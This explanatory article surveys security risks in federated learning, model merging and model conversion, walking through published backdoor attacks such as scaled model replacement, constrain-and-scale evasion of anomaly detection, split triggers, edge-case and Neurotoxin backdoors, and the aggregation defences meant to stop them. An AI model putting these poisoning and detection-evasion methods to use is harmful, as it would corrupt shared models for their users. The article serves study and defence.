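# Security risks of building AI models with untrusted collaborators: federated learning, model merging and model conversion

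## What is collaborative model development, and where does trust come in?

In collaborative model development, several parties who cannot fully check one another's work build one AI model. *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, an online security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists three forms. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the results to a central server, which combines them. In model merging, someone adds together modules that other people have trained. In model conversion, a service rewrites a model file in another format or numerical precision.

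These arrangements lower some risks. When training data stays with its owners, an attacker can no longer steal all of it from one place. But OWASP also warns that collaboration extends the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can get in, which makes the model easier to corrupt. Each of those points lies on a trust boundary, where one party accepts something from another and cannot fully check how the other made it. A contributor is anyone across that boundary who supplies an update, a module or a model file that others will use.

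### Weights, training and base models

A neural network turns an input into an output using many grids of numbers, called weights. A large model has billions of them. To train the model, a developer runs it on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss (the gradient), and moves every weight a small step that way. Repeating this over many examples produces the finished model. Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules, so anyone who receives the weights gets a long list of numbers whose effects show only when the model runs.

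Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from a base model that someone else has trained on general data. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job.

A common starting point also makes it possible to combine models. McMahan, Moore and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged their weights (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network.

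### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues, who worked at Google, designed federated learning for data such as typed messages and photos, which phone owners may not want on a company's server. Their method, federated averaging, runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participating devices (the clients) and sends them the current shared model.
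2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, often passing over that data several times.
3. Each client sends back its new weights, or the difference between the new weights and the old ones. That difference is the client's update.
4. The server averages the results, counting each client in proportion to its number of training examples, and the average becomes the new shared model.

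Let w stand for the shared weights at the start of the round, wₖ for the weights that client k returns, nₖ for its number of examples, and n for the total over the clients in that round. The last step is then

w(new) = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

If three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, their models count for 10%, 30% and 60%. Because the fractions add up to one, the same rule works on the updates:

w(new) = w + Σ (nₖ / n) · (wₖ − w)

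An aggregation rule is any rule that combines updates into a new shared model, and this is the simplest in common use. It combines whatever numbers the clients return, without checking them, and weights each client's numbers by its share of the training examples. The server also has to trust clients about how many examples they hold, because it never receives the examples and cannot count them. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks on federated learning, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give all clients equal weight in their experiments, which incidentally prevents a client from gaining influence by overstating how many examples it has.

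McMahan and colleagues presented federated learning as a gain in security as well as privacy, because an attacker who wants the data must go to the device and can't find a second copy in the cloud. OWASP says federated learning creates more room for poisoning, since some of its many clients may be malicious. These views are compatible, because McMahan and colleagues were concerned with who can read the data and OWASP with who can change the model. The experiments by McMahan and colleagues left out clients that send corrupted updates. Protecting the data can still make it harder to protect the model. Averaging works without knowing which client sent which update, so McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send theirs anonymously, but an operator who allows this cannot trace a bad update to its sender.

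Federated learning has long been in practical use. Zhang and colleagues list next-word and emoji prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small businesses at the Chinese bank WeBank. A more open variant is permissionless training, where anyone may join a training run without vetting.

### Adapters, task vectors and merging

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned version takes up as much space as the original. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes per version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way. Their low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves an original weight matrix W₀ as it is and trains only a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices:

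W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered base model. (In practice a constant also scales the product BA.)

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a matrix with sides of 4096 and a correction of rank 8. The full matrix holds 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 weights, while the correction needs 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues corrected only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and shrank the file for each version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

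Such a set of corrections is called an adapter, and it is small enough to share easily as a download. But its size is a poor guide to its influence. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt the model to a new task. A user can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it for another, or permanently add BA to W₀. If BA is added, the model runs as fast as the original, and the adapter is no longer a separate part.

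Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, described fine-tuning in a similar way for the model as a whole. Subtract the base model's weights θ₀ from the fine-tuned weights θ, and the result is a task vector:

τ = θ − θ₀

For a matrix with a LoRA correction, the task vector is simply BA. Merging adds several task vectors to the base model, each multiplied by a number λ, its merging coefficient. In the general form that *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses, every task vector has its own coefficient:

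θ(merged) = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ · τᵢ

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.62 in a version fine-tuned for translation and 0.46 in a version fine-tuned for arithmetic. The task vectors have values of 0.12 and −0.04 at that position. With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.54. Repeating this calculation for every weight gives the merged model, without further training or any of the contributors' data.

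Model merging works surprisingly well. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks and merged the resulting models in every combination. Merged pairs kept on average 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

They also tried merging with strangers' models. They found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, added the task vector of each to their own fine-tuned language models, and kept the model and coefficient that scored best on held-out examples. Average scores on four text classification tasks rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6. The procedure selects modules much as people do in practice, and it would accept a module with a hidden fault as long as the fault did not lower the score.

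Another of their experiments gives an idea of how little an ordinary score can reveal. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, and the share of toxic outputs rose from 4.8% to 57%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, barely moved, from 16.4 to 16.6. (Their purpose was benign. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model brought toxic outputs down to 0.8%.)

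### Conversion services

Developers convert a model to another file format so that different programs can read it, or to a lower precision, which stores each weight with fewer digits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Conversion is not meant to teach the model anything. Changing the format should leave every weight as it was, and changing the precision should only round the weights. Conversion is a chore, so people readily hand it to a shared service and accept a complete model back.

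*LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in OWASP's list of ten security risks for applications built on large language models, warns that attackers can exploit merging and conversion services in shared environments. It cites a real case in which the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated how to hijack a converter on Hugging Face. OWASP (2026) has since issued a new edition of the list, which still has categories for supply chain risks and for data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

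### Backdoors and the ways to plant them

Leakage of participants' private data is a separate risk. OWASP notes that a dishonest operator of the central server can reconstruct some of that data from the updates. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, lists privacy compromises separately from integrity violations, in which an attacker changes what a model does.

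The integrity attack that causes the most concern is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. The input pattern that activates it is called the trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads stop signs correctly unless they carry a certain sticker, in which case it mistakes them for speed limit signs.

Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger. If a model misreads 930 out of 1,000 stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs, the ASR is 93%. Interpreting the ASR requires two other measurements. One is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a model that has become useless will not stay in service for long. The other is the ASR of a model that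 nobody has attacked, because mistakes sometimes produce the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues rank attacks by adding the ASR to the fraction of normal accuracy that the model keeps, so a perfect backdoor scores 2.

According to OWASP, backdoors are hard to find because a model contains no code to review for them, people can't interpret its weights by looking at them, and testers mostly try normal cases.

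An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training examples or through the weights. Data poisoning corrupts the examples. A malicious client might relabel some of its pictures and then run the normal training program, which turns them into a harmful update. Model poisoning changes the weights or the update directly, so the attacker can also send numbers that normal training would never have produced. Which methods an attacker can use depends on their access. Someone who can only type into a keyboard app can poison data, while someone who controls the software on the phone, or who publishes a module, can do both. Terminology varies. OWASP, for example, uses "broad model poisoning" to include data poisoning.

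Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general. OWASP calls this sabotage and considers it relatively easy to detect because the damage shows on regular inputs. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong output. Backdoors are targeted attacks that use a trigger, but a targeted attack can also work without one, for instance by teaching a model to always mistake one class of object for another. In the literature that Zhang and colleagues survey, most model poisoning is untargeted and most data poisoning is targeted. This is a convention of the field, and an attacker can also edit weights to plant a backdoor.

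### What each side can see

How easily an outsider can plant a backdoor, and how easily the receiver can find it, depends a good deal on what each knows about the other.

| | Federated learning | Model merging | Model conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider hands over | An update to the shared model | An adapter or a complete fine-tuned model | A rewritten copy of the whole model |
| How often | In every round for which the server picks the client | Once per published version | Once per conversion |
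| What the receiver can inspect | The update, though neither the data nor the training behind it; some systems encrypt updates so that the server sees only their sum | All the weights of the module, its behaviour alone, and its behaviour after merging | The old and the new file side by side, if the receiver kept the old one |
| What the outsider does not know or control | When its turn will come, what the other clients send, and usually how many there are and how the server is set up | Which other modules go into the merge, and with what coefficients | Which models people submit, and whether they compare the result with the original |

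A malicious client in federated learning may get many attempts to influence the shared model. Each time the server picks it, it receives the latest version and can test whether its earlier updates had an effect. But the other clients' updates dilute its own. With 100 equally weighted clients in a round, each contributes only 1% of a plain average. Some of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe also require knowing what the other clients send, which a lone participant would not normally know, so results for those attacks reflect the worst case more than the usual one.

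An attacker who publishes a malicious module does not know how it will be merged, because the person merging it picks the coefficients after the module is public and may add other modules that the attacker has never seen. The receiver can test the module for as long as they like, but without knowing the trigger they may never find the behaviour they are looking for.

A hijacked conversion service returns the entire model, so no other contributions dilute its changes. It is also the easiest outsider to catch, if someone compares its output with the original. Another outsider in conversion is whoever made the original file. This person does not run the conversion and cannot choose the target format or precision, but the popular ones are few enough to guess.

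## How can one participant plant a backdoor in federated learning?

The obvious method is data poisoning, such as adding pictures of green cars labelled "bird" to a client's training data. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used this as their baseline in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) and found that it hardly works. Averaging cancels most of one client's contribution, and later rounds soon remove the rest. The server would have to pick the attacker often, and even then the model would learn the backdoor very slowly.

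Bagdasaryan and colleagues developed a form of model poisoning called model replacement, in which the attacker multiplies its update by a large number before sending it. With the right multiplier, a single update can replace the shared model with the attacker's version.

### The arithmetic of model replacement

Suppose m clients take part in a round and the server weights them equally. With w for the shared weights and wₖ for client k's, as before, the averaging rule becomes

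w(new) = w + (1/m) · Σ (wₖ − w)

The attacker has trained a backdoored model with weights x and wants w(new) to equal x. Put x on the left, separate the attacker's own submission a from the others, and solve for a:

a = w + m · (x − w) − Σ(others) (wₖ − w)

The attacker cannot see the last term, which is the sum of the honest updates. But once the model has nearly converged, meaning that further training barely improves it, the honest updates pull in different directions and mostly cancel out. The attacker can then treat their sum as zero:

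a ≈ w + m · (x − w)

So the attacker multiplies the change it wants by the number of clients, and this undoes the division by m in the average.

In a round with 100 equally weighted clients, suppose one of the model's weights is 0.50 and the attacker must raise it to 0.80 to plant the backdoor. If the attacker submits 0.80 and everyone else returns 0.50, the average rises only to 0.503. The attacker therefore submits 0.50 + 100 × 0.30 = 30.5. The other 99 clients add 49.5, which brings the total to 80 and the average to 0.80. Small honest updates make little difference. If each of the other clients lowers the weight by 0.001, the average is about 0.799.

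The same calculation applies to every weight in the model. If the server averages clients' changes in proportion to their number of examples, the multiplier is the inverse of the attacker's share, so a client with 2% of the round's examples multiplies its change by 50. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues point out in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) that full replacement requires a nearly converged model and near-perfect knowledge of figures such as the number of users. But a rough guess can still do damage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed a multiplier of 100 for full replacement in their word-prediction task, and smaller multipliers also produced a high ASR.

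An update of 30 stands out when honest updates are close to zero, and the server can limit it without knowing its purpose. One common limit is a cap on an update's norm, which measures its overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds the cap, the server shrinks every entry by the same factor to bring the norm down to the cap.

In the one-weight example, a cap of 1 cuts the attacker's update from 30 to 1. After division by 100, the shared weight moves from 0.50 to 0.51, a thirtieth of the intended distance. It would take 30 such updates to cover the whole distance, from accomplices in the same round or from one attacker over many rounds, and honest clients might pull the weight back in the meantime. With a cap of S, each client can move the shared model by at most S/m per round.

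The cap makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested caps together with a little random noise in rounds of 1,000 clients. The attack stayed effective when the attacker controlled at least 50 of the clients (5%). At one of the caps, the updates for five of their ten backdoors exceeded the limit.

An attacker can also plan for the server's cap on update size. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the weight change below M/β during training, where M is the cap and β is the factor by which the attacker then multiplies the update. The multiplied update stays within the cap, so the server doesn't scale it down. But the attacker has to find a backdoor that needs only a small change to the weights.

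### What a single attacker achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and the server picked ten clients per round. The backdoor made the model label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. These are semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, so nobody has to alter the picture.

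The second task was next-word prediction, with 83,293 Reddit users representing phone owners. The server picked 100 of them per round to train the model. The backdoor made the model follow the opening of a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose, such as a brand name.

One malicious client could plant the backdoor in a single round on both tasks. The attack success rate rose to almost 100% immediately after the poisoned round, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed to introduce the backdoor. A single scaled update could also plant ten sentence backdoors at once, each with an attack success rate of at least 90%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than 1%.

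In a longer test over 100 rounds, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the clients. On images, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On word prediction, model replacement reached a mean ASR of 50% with 0.01% of the clients, or eight out of about 80,000. Data poisoning needed far more clients for the same result, though the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and 2.5% (about 2,000) in another.

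The image experiments used fairly few original pictures. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 with the striped wall. The attacker trained on all but three pictures of each kind, and the researchers tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of those three. They also kept pictures with the backdoor feature out of the honest clients' data. They report that the attack still succeeds when honest clients have similar pictures, but that the backdoor disappears sooner.

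### Making the update look normal

A server that can inspect individual updates might reject a heavily scaled one as an anomaly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore made evasion part of the attacker's training, in a method they call constrain-and-scale. To the usual loss they add a term that measures how unusual the model looks:

L(total) = α · L(task) + (1 − α) · L(anomaly)

L(task) measures errors on both ordinary and backdoor examples. L(anomaly) can be any measure the server might use to spot outliers, such as the distance between the submitted model and the current shared one. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

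Suppose one candidate model has a task loss of 0.1 and an anomaly score of 0.9, while another has a task loss of 0.2 and an anomaly score of 0.3. With α at 1, only the task loss counts, so the first model is better. With α at 0.5, the totals are 0.5 and 0.25, so training favours the second model, which makes a few more errors but is harder to tell from an honest one. The attacker still scales the chosen model before sending it.

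Constrain-and-scale assumes that the attacker knows which test the server uses. Security researchers often make this assumption, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy. One experiment used a detector that compared the direction of each submitted model with that of the previous shared model. When the submitted models scored as equally normal, constrain-and-scale had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than training without regard to the detector and then scaling less.

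Several attackers can also divide one large change among themselves. With five malicious clients among 100, each update stayed within the normal range and the attack success rate still reached 50%. The normal range is wide because people's data, and therefore their honest updates, differ a lot, which helps the attacker. Secure aggregation encrypts the updates so that the server sees only their sum and cannot inspect them individually.

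Heavy scaling worked less well in later tests. According to *Attack of the Tails*, the main finding of Sun and colleagues was that a cap and a little noise can largely stop model replacement. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling malicious weights by factors of 5 and 10 raised the ASR only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

### Splitting a trigger among several attackers

When several malicious clients train on the same trigger, their updates are similar and may be far from the honest ones. Some aggregation rules therefore give less weight to clients whose updates are unusually alike or far from the rest. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, proposed the distributed backdoor attack to get around these rules. The attack divides the trigger, for example a pattern of pixels, into parts. Each malicious client trains on pictures that contain only its own part, with the same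 wrong label. No client trains on the complete trigger, but the attacker uses it on the finished model.

The resulting backdoor was stronger than one trained on the whole pattern. In one example from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the poisoned model still classified a 4 correctly when the picture contained any one of the pattern's four parts, but classified it as a 2 when all four were present.

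Xie and colleagues used loan records and three image datasets to compare this with attackers who shared one complete trigger. In the MNIST test with scaled updates, the split trigger still had an ASR of 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the complete one. The researchers matched the total number of altered pixels, but some of that lead may be because the four attackers with partial triggers sent their scaled updates in four separate rounds, while the attacker with the complete trigger sent only one.

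They also tested both versions without scaling against an aggregation rule that gives less weight to clients with similar updates. On MNIST, the split trigger had an ASR of 91.55% by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the complete trigger. However, all the attackers took part in every round of this test, so four of the ten clients were malicious each time, which is very different from a single attacker who has to wait to be selected.

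When all the attackers sent scaled updates in the same round, the combined change was so large that the model failed at its ordinary task. On Tiny-ImageNet, an image dataset with 200 classes, a multiplier of 110 cut ordinary accuracy to 2.75% in the round of the attack. Accuracy usually recovers within a few dozen rounds, but an operator who tests the model after every round would notice the drop.

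### Targeting rare inputs

Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the backdoor pictures only to the attacker. Sun and colleagues allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, which is more realistic and makes the attack harder, because honest clients then train the model to give the right answer. They found that without any defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of attackers among the clients.

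Wang and colleagues responded by choosing inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. They call these edge cases: natural inputs that an ordinary model would usually get right but that lie in the tail of the data distribution. Formally, every input in the attacker's set has a probability of at most p, for some small p above zero. (Inputs with a probability of zero would be easier to detect.)

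The attack on CIFAR-10 used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in the dataset, labelled as trucks. The attack on digit recognition used handwritten sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, labelled as ones. Attacks on other tasks used positive tweets about a particular film director, sentences about Athens, and pictures of people in traditional dress.

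Because edge-case backdoors target rare inputs, an attacker could plant them by changing only its training data and then running the normal training program. Earlier papers had found such data poisoning nearly useless. Across five image and text tasks, the attacks worked when between 0.5% and 1% of all clients were malicious. If malicious clients took part less often, the backdoor took longer to appear, but it still appeared if training continued long enough.

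Attackers with full control of their software did better than those who could only change their training data. They could constrain their model during training so that it stayed close to the shared one. With carefully tuned limits, these attacks passed every defence in the experiments, including Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging them all. Krum blocked the data-only attack, but it sometimes helped the attackers who controlled their software, because when it picked the malicious update it ignored all the honest ones.

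The attack weakened as honest clients received more correctly labelled edge cases. It was still fairly strong when they held half of these examples, and weaker when they held 90%. This suggests that a durable edge-case backdoor would affect few users, because the safest inputs for the attacker are ones that few people ever encounter. Wang and colleagues are concerned that those users could belong to a small community where unusual handwriting or traditional dress may be typical.

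They also argue that the problem is fundamental, and prove that for certain networks the existence of adversarial examples implies the existence of backdoors. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model err. If a small change to the input can alter the numbers inside the network enough to produce the wrong answer, a suitable change to one layer's weights can have the same effect on the unaltered input. The size of that weight change is at most proportional to the size of the input change.

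The proof requires the layer's responses to all the examples to be linearly independent, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples. Ordinary networks trained on large datasets do not meet this condition, so the theorem explains why backdoors are plausible but does not establish how easy they are to plant in practice. In the experiments, though, wider networks with more spare capacity were easier to backdoor than narrow ones, which fits the general idea.

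### Why backdoors fade

After the attacker leaves, honest clients keep training, and their updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. In the earlier example, the attacker moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.80. If the honest clients' data favour 0.50 and each round closes 10% of the remaining gap, about half of the attacker's change is gone after seven rounds. At 1% per round, this takes 69 rounds. If a weight plays no part in the honest clients' task, their updates leave the attacker's change in place.

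Researchers have long known of a similar effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability at one task while it trains on another. A backdoor is like a second task that only the attacker trains the model to perform.

A backdoor fades faster when it overlaps more with honest data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the one for green cars, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' pictures. Backdoors triggered by sentences with common openings also faded faster, but one of the weaker sentence backdoors stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single poisoned update.

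In the word predictor, 94% of the weights belonged to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. Each client changed only the embeddings of words in its own posts. A backdoor tied to rare words was therefore stored partly in weights that few honest clients changed.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when the attacker plants it. In a training run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors from the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, all the clients' updates reflect the same common patterns, so they add up to a large change that overwrites the attacker's. Later updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out. This cancellation helps the backdoor survive and also makes model replacement more accurate.

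On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell after the attack and then rose again without further help from the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the cautious way they trained the malicious model, which left it close to the old shared model. They say updates from honest participants first moved the weights out of the small region where the backdoor worked, and later training moved them back.

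### Using weights that others seldom change

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) bases an attack on this explanation of fading. In normal training, a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of the size of an update, so a backdoor confined to the other weights should meet less interference. The attacker can find those other weights without seeing anyone's data. Every participating client receives the shared model, so the attacker can observe which weights changed most in the last round and avoid them.

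The Neurotoxin paper compares attacks by lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker's last update during which the attack success rate stays above 50%. On a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 67. The advantage was greatest for backdoors that are hard to maintain. With a single common word as the trigger, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and Neurotoxin lasted 122.

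They repeated the comparison on ten language and image tasks, and in most cases the backdoor lasted two to five times as long as before. When 100 clients took part in each round instead of ten, the backdoors lasted 56 and 154 rounds. In that run, only 150 of 300,000 updates, or one in 2,000, were malicious.

The server capped the size of every update in all the experiments, so the attacker had to send many small updates instead of one huge one, as expected from the earlier arithmetic. The attacker took part in at least 40 rounds, because the ordinary backdoor needed that many to reach full strength.

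Neurotoxin's design also makes it more sensitive to noise. When the server added a little random noise to the weights, the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary backdoor's fell from 17 to 13. Neurotoxin still lasted longer, but it lost a larger share of its lifespan. It relies on weights that honest clients barely change, and the noise disturbs those weights more than honest training does. An ordinary backdoor uses weights that honest training already disturbs, so the added noise has little effect on it.

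Later papers looked for other ways to make backdoors last. *PerDoor* (2022) varies the trigger from one input to the next, and notes that most earlier attacks aimed for a high ASR right after the poisoned round and were not built to persist. *Chameleon* (2023) uses the relationships between training images to prolong backdoors in image classifiers, again with a cap on update size. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of partial triggers by training on many more combinations of the parts. On a traffic-sign dataset, its ASR 120 rounds after the attack was more than 50% above the baseline's.

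*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents a method designed to separate the backdoor from the main task as far as possible, so that honest updates hardly affect the backdoor. Its introduction still describes long-term durability as underexplored, and many earlier attacks as needing either a large share of malicious clients or explicit scaling.

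### How the attacks compare

The papers that introduced these attacks used different tasks, attackers and baselines, so their figures are hard to compare. For their *SoK* benchmark, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested model replacement, the distributed backdoor attack, edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin under common conditions and averaged the results over 17 defences. The table shows these averages in percent, with ordinary data poisoning in the first row.

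| Attack | ASR, MNIST | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy, MNIST | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same complete trigger for all attackers, no scaling | 73.3 | 74.2 | 94.2 | 69.7 |
| Model replacement | 58.4 | 57.3 | 69.9 | 63.4 |
| Distributed backdoor attack | 39.6 | 63.3 | 93.3 | 69.3 |
| Edge-case backdoor | 59.7 | 40.5 | 84.5 | 66.2 |
| Neurotoxin | 52.2 | 25.5 | 82.9 | 69.0 |
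| No attack | – | – | 95.1 | 71.2 |

The plain attack, which had failed for a single client in 2018, did best on both datasets. Model replacement reduced accuracy on MNIST by about 25 percentage points, enough for an operator to notice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the plain attack's success to its simplicity. The more elaborate methods have several settings that the attacker must adjust to each dataset and training method, and poor settings may weaken the backdoor or make training fail.

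The comparison also favors the plain attack because all clients took part in every round, so malicious clients could build up a backdoor slowly and renew it before it faded. Model replacement was designed for an attacker who takes part in only one round, and Neurotoxin for one who has to stop taking part, so this benchmark is unlikely to reveal much of either method's advantage.

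## Can the server filter out poisoned updates?

A server that receives a hundred updates may have reason to think that some are malicious, but it cannot look at the data behind them. It can only compare the updates with one another or with a reference of its own. Most defences therefore change the aggregation rule. Robust aggregation means combining updates by a rule that limits the effect of a malicious minority. (Papers on the subject often call the bad participants Byzantine, a term from distributed computing that also covers faulty machines.)

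Plain averaging does not limit how far one client can shift the result. Suppose five clients propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and −50 to one weight. The four honest values average 1.05, but the fifth brings the overall mean to −9.16, reversing the direction of the change and making it almost nine times as large.

### What each rule does with a bad update

To take the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the proposed values for each weight separately and picks the middle one. In the sorted list −50, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the attacker had sent −5,000,000 instead of −50. As long as honest clients are in the majority, the median lies within the range of honest values. How close it is to the honest average depends on how much the honest clients agree.

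The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. The server drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value at each end removes the honest 1.2 as well as the attacker's value, and leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.0. The server has to drop at least as many values at each end as there are attackers, so it needs an upper limit on the number of attackers, which it cannot observe.

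Krum compares whole updates. With m clients and at most c attackers, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − c − 2 nearest neighbours. It keeps only the update with the smallest total. With five clients and one attacker, the server uses each update's two nearest neighbours. The total for 1.0 is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which ties with 1.1 for the smallest, while the total for −50 is more than 5,000. Krum can tolerate malicious clients only if they make up slightly less than half of the group at most, and it relies on honest updates lying close together. It is also slow for large groups, because comparing 1,000 clients with one another takes 499,500 distance calculations.

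Krum has two common variants, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. In Multi-Krum, the server averages several of the updates with the lowest totals. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then takes a kind of trimmed mean for each weight. This protects against a large change to a single weight, which can go undetected in Krum because it barely affects a distance calculated over millions of weights. But Bulyan's guarantee holds only if fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious.

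Norm clipping, the cap on update size from the previous section, shrinks a bad update but doesn't remove it. With a cap of 1.2, the −50 becomes −1.2 and the average is 0.6. The average now has the right sign, but the attacker has still cut the change by almost half. The server can then add random noise to every weight to mask what remains of the attack. This works if a backdoor needs a larger change than honest learning does, and if the model can tolerate the noise.

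FLTrust gives the server its own reference. *FLTrust* (2020) proposes that the server collect a small, clean dataset and train on it in every round. This produces a server update g₀. Each client's update gᵢ then gets a trust score based on the angle between the two, as if they were arrows in a space with one dimension per weight:

Sᵢ = max(0, cos θᵢ)

An update that points in the same direction as the server's scores 1, one at 60 degrees to it scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more scores 0. The server rescales all client updates to the length of its own and averages them, using the scores as weights. If g₀ is positive in the five-client example, the −50 scores 0 and does not affect the average. FLTrust does not require an honest majority of clients, but the server's data must resemble theirs.

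FLAME combines several of these ideas. The server clusters the updates by the angles between them and treats the ones that point in similar directions as honest. It clips those to the median norm, averages them and adds noise in proportion to that norm. FLAME works only if a majority of participants are honest and malicious updates point in a noticeably different direction from honest ones.

None of these rules guarantees that a backdoor will fail on a particular input. CRFL, a certified defence, can give that guarantee within limits. During training, the server clips the weights of the shared model and adds noise to them. When someone uses the model, many noisy copies classify the same input, and the most common answer is used. A proof guarantees that the attack cannot have changed this answer, but only if the majority is large and the attacker's influence was small enough.

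### Attacks that stay within the normal range

Robust rules are good at removing extreme values like −50, so attackers send values that stand out less. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack in which all the attackers send the same values, shifting many weights by a small amount. How large a shift they can make without being filtered out depends on how much honest clients' updates naturally vary.

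Suppose 12 of 50 clients are malicious. To control the median of a weight, the attackers need 26 of the 50 submitted values to be at or above their own, so 14 of the 38 honest values must be higher than theirs. If honest values follow a bell curve, 14 out of 38 (37%) lie more than about 0.34 standard deviations above the mean. The attackers therefore all submit the mean plus 0.34 standard deviations. In the sorted list, 24 honest values come before theirs and 14 come after, so the attackers' value is the median. A filter that removes outliers has no basis for singling them out, because more than a third of the honest clients look more extreme.

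That figure comes from the formula in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* had a slightly different formula, which gives 0.58. The attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own clients' data alone.

A small shift in one round does little, but the attackers repeat it in every round and in many weights. With 20% of clients malicious, an image classifier for CIFAR-10 lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean, but only 28% under plain averaging. Averaging dilutes a small shift among all the clients, while Krum may select the malicious update, as it did in some of the edge-case attacks. However, the shift in this test was one standard deviation, about three times the 0.34 in the example.

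Backdoors needed a smaller shift, well below 0.34. With 12 malicious clients out of 51, a patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture triggered the attacker's label 81% to 95% of the time under the three robust rules, compared with 7% under plain averaging. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56%, a drop an operator might blame on a difficult task. Going back to plain averaging would leave the server open to model replacement again.

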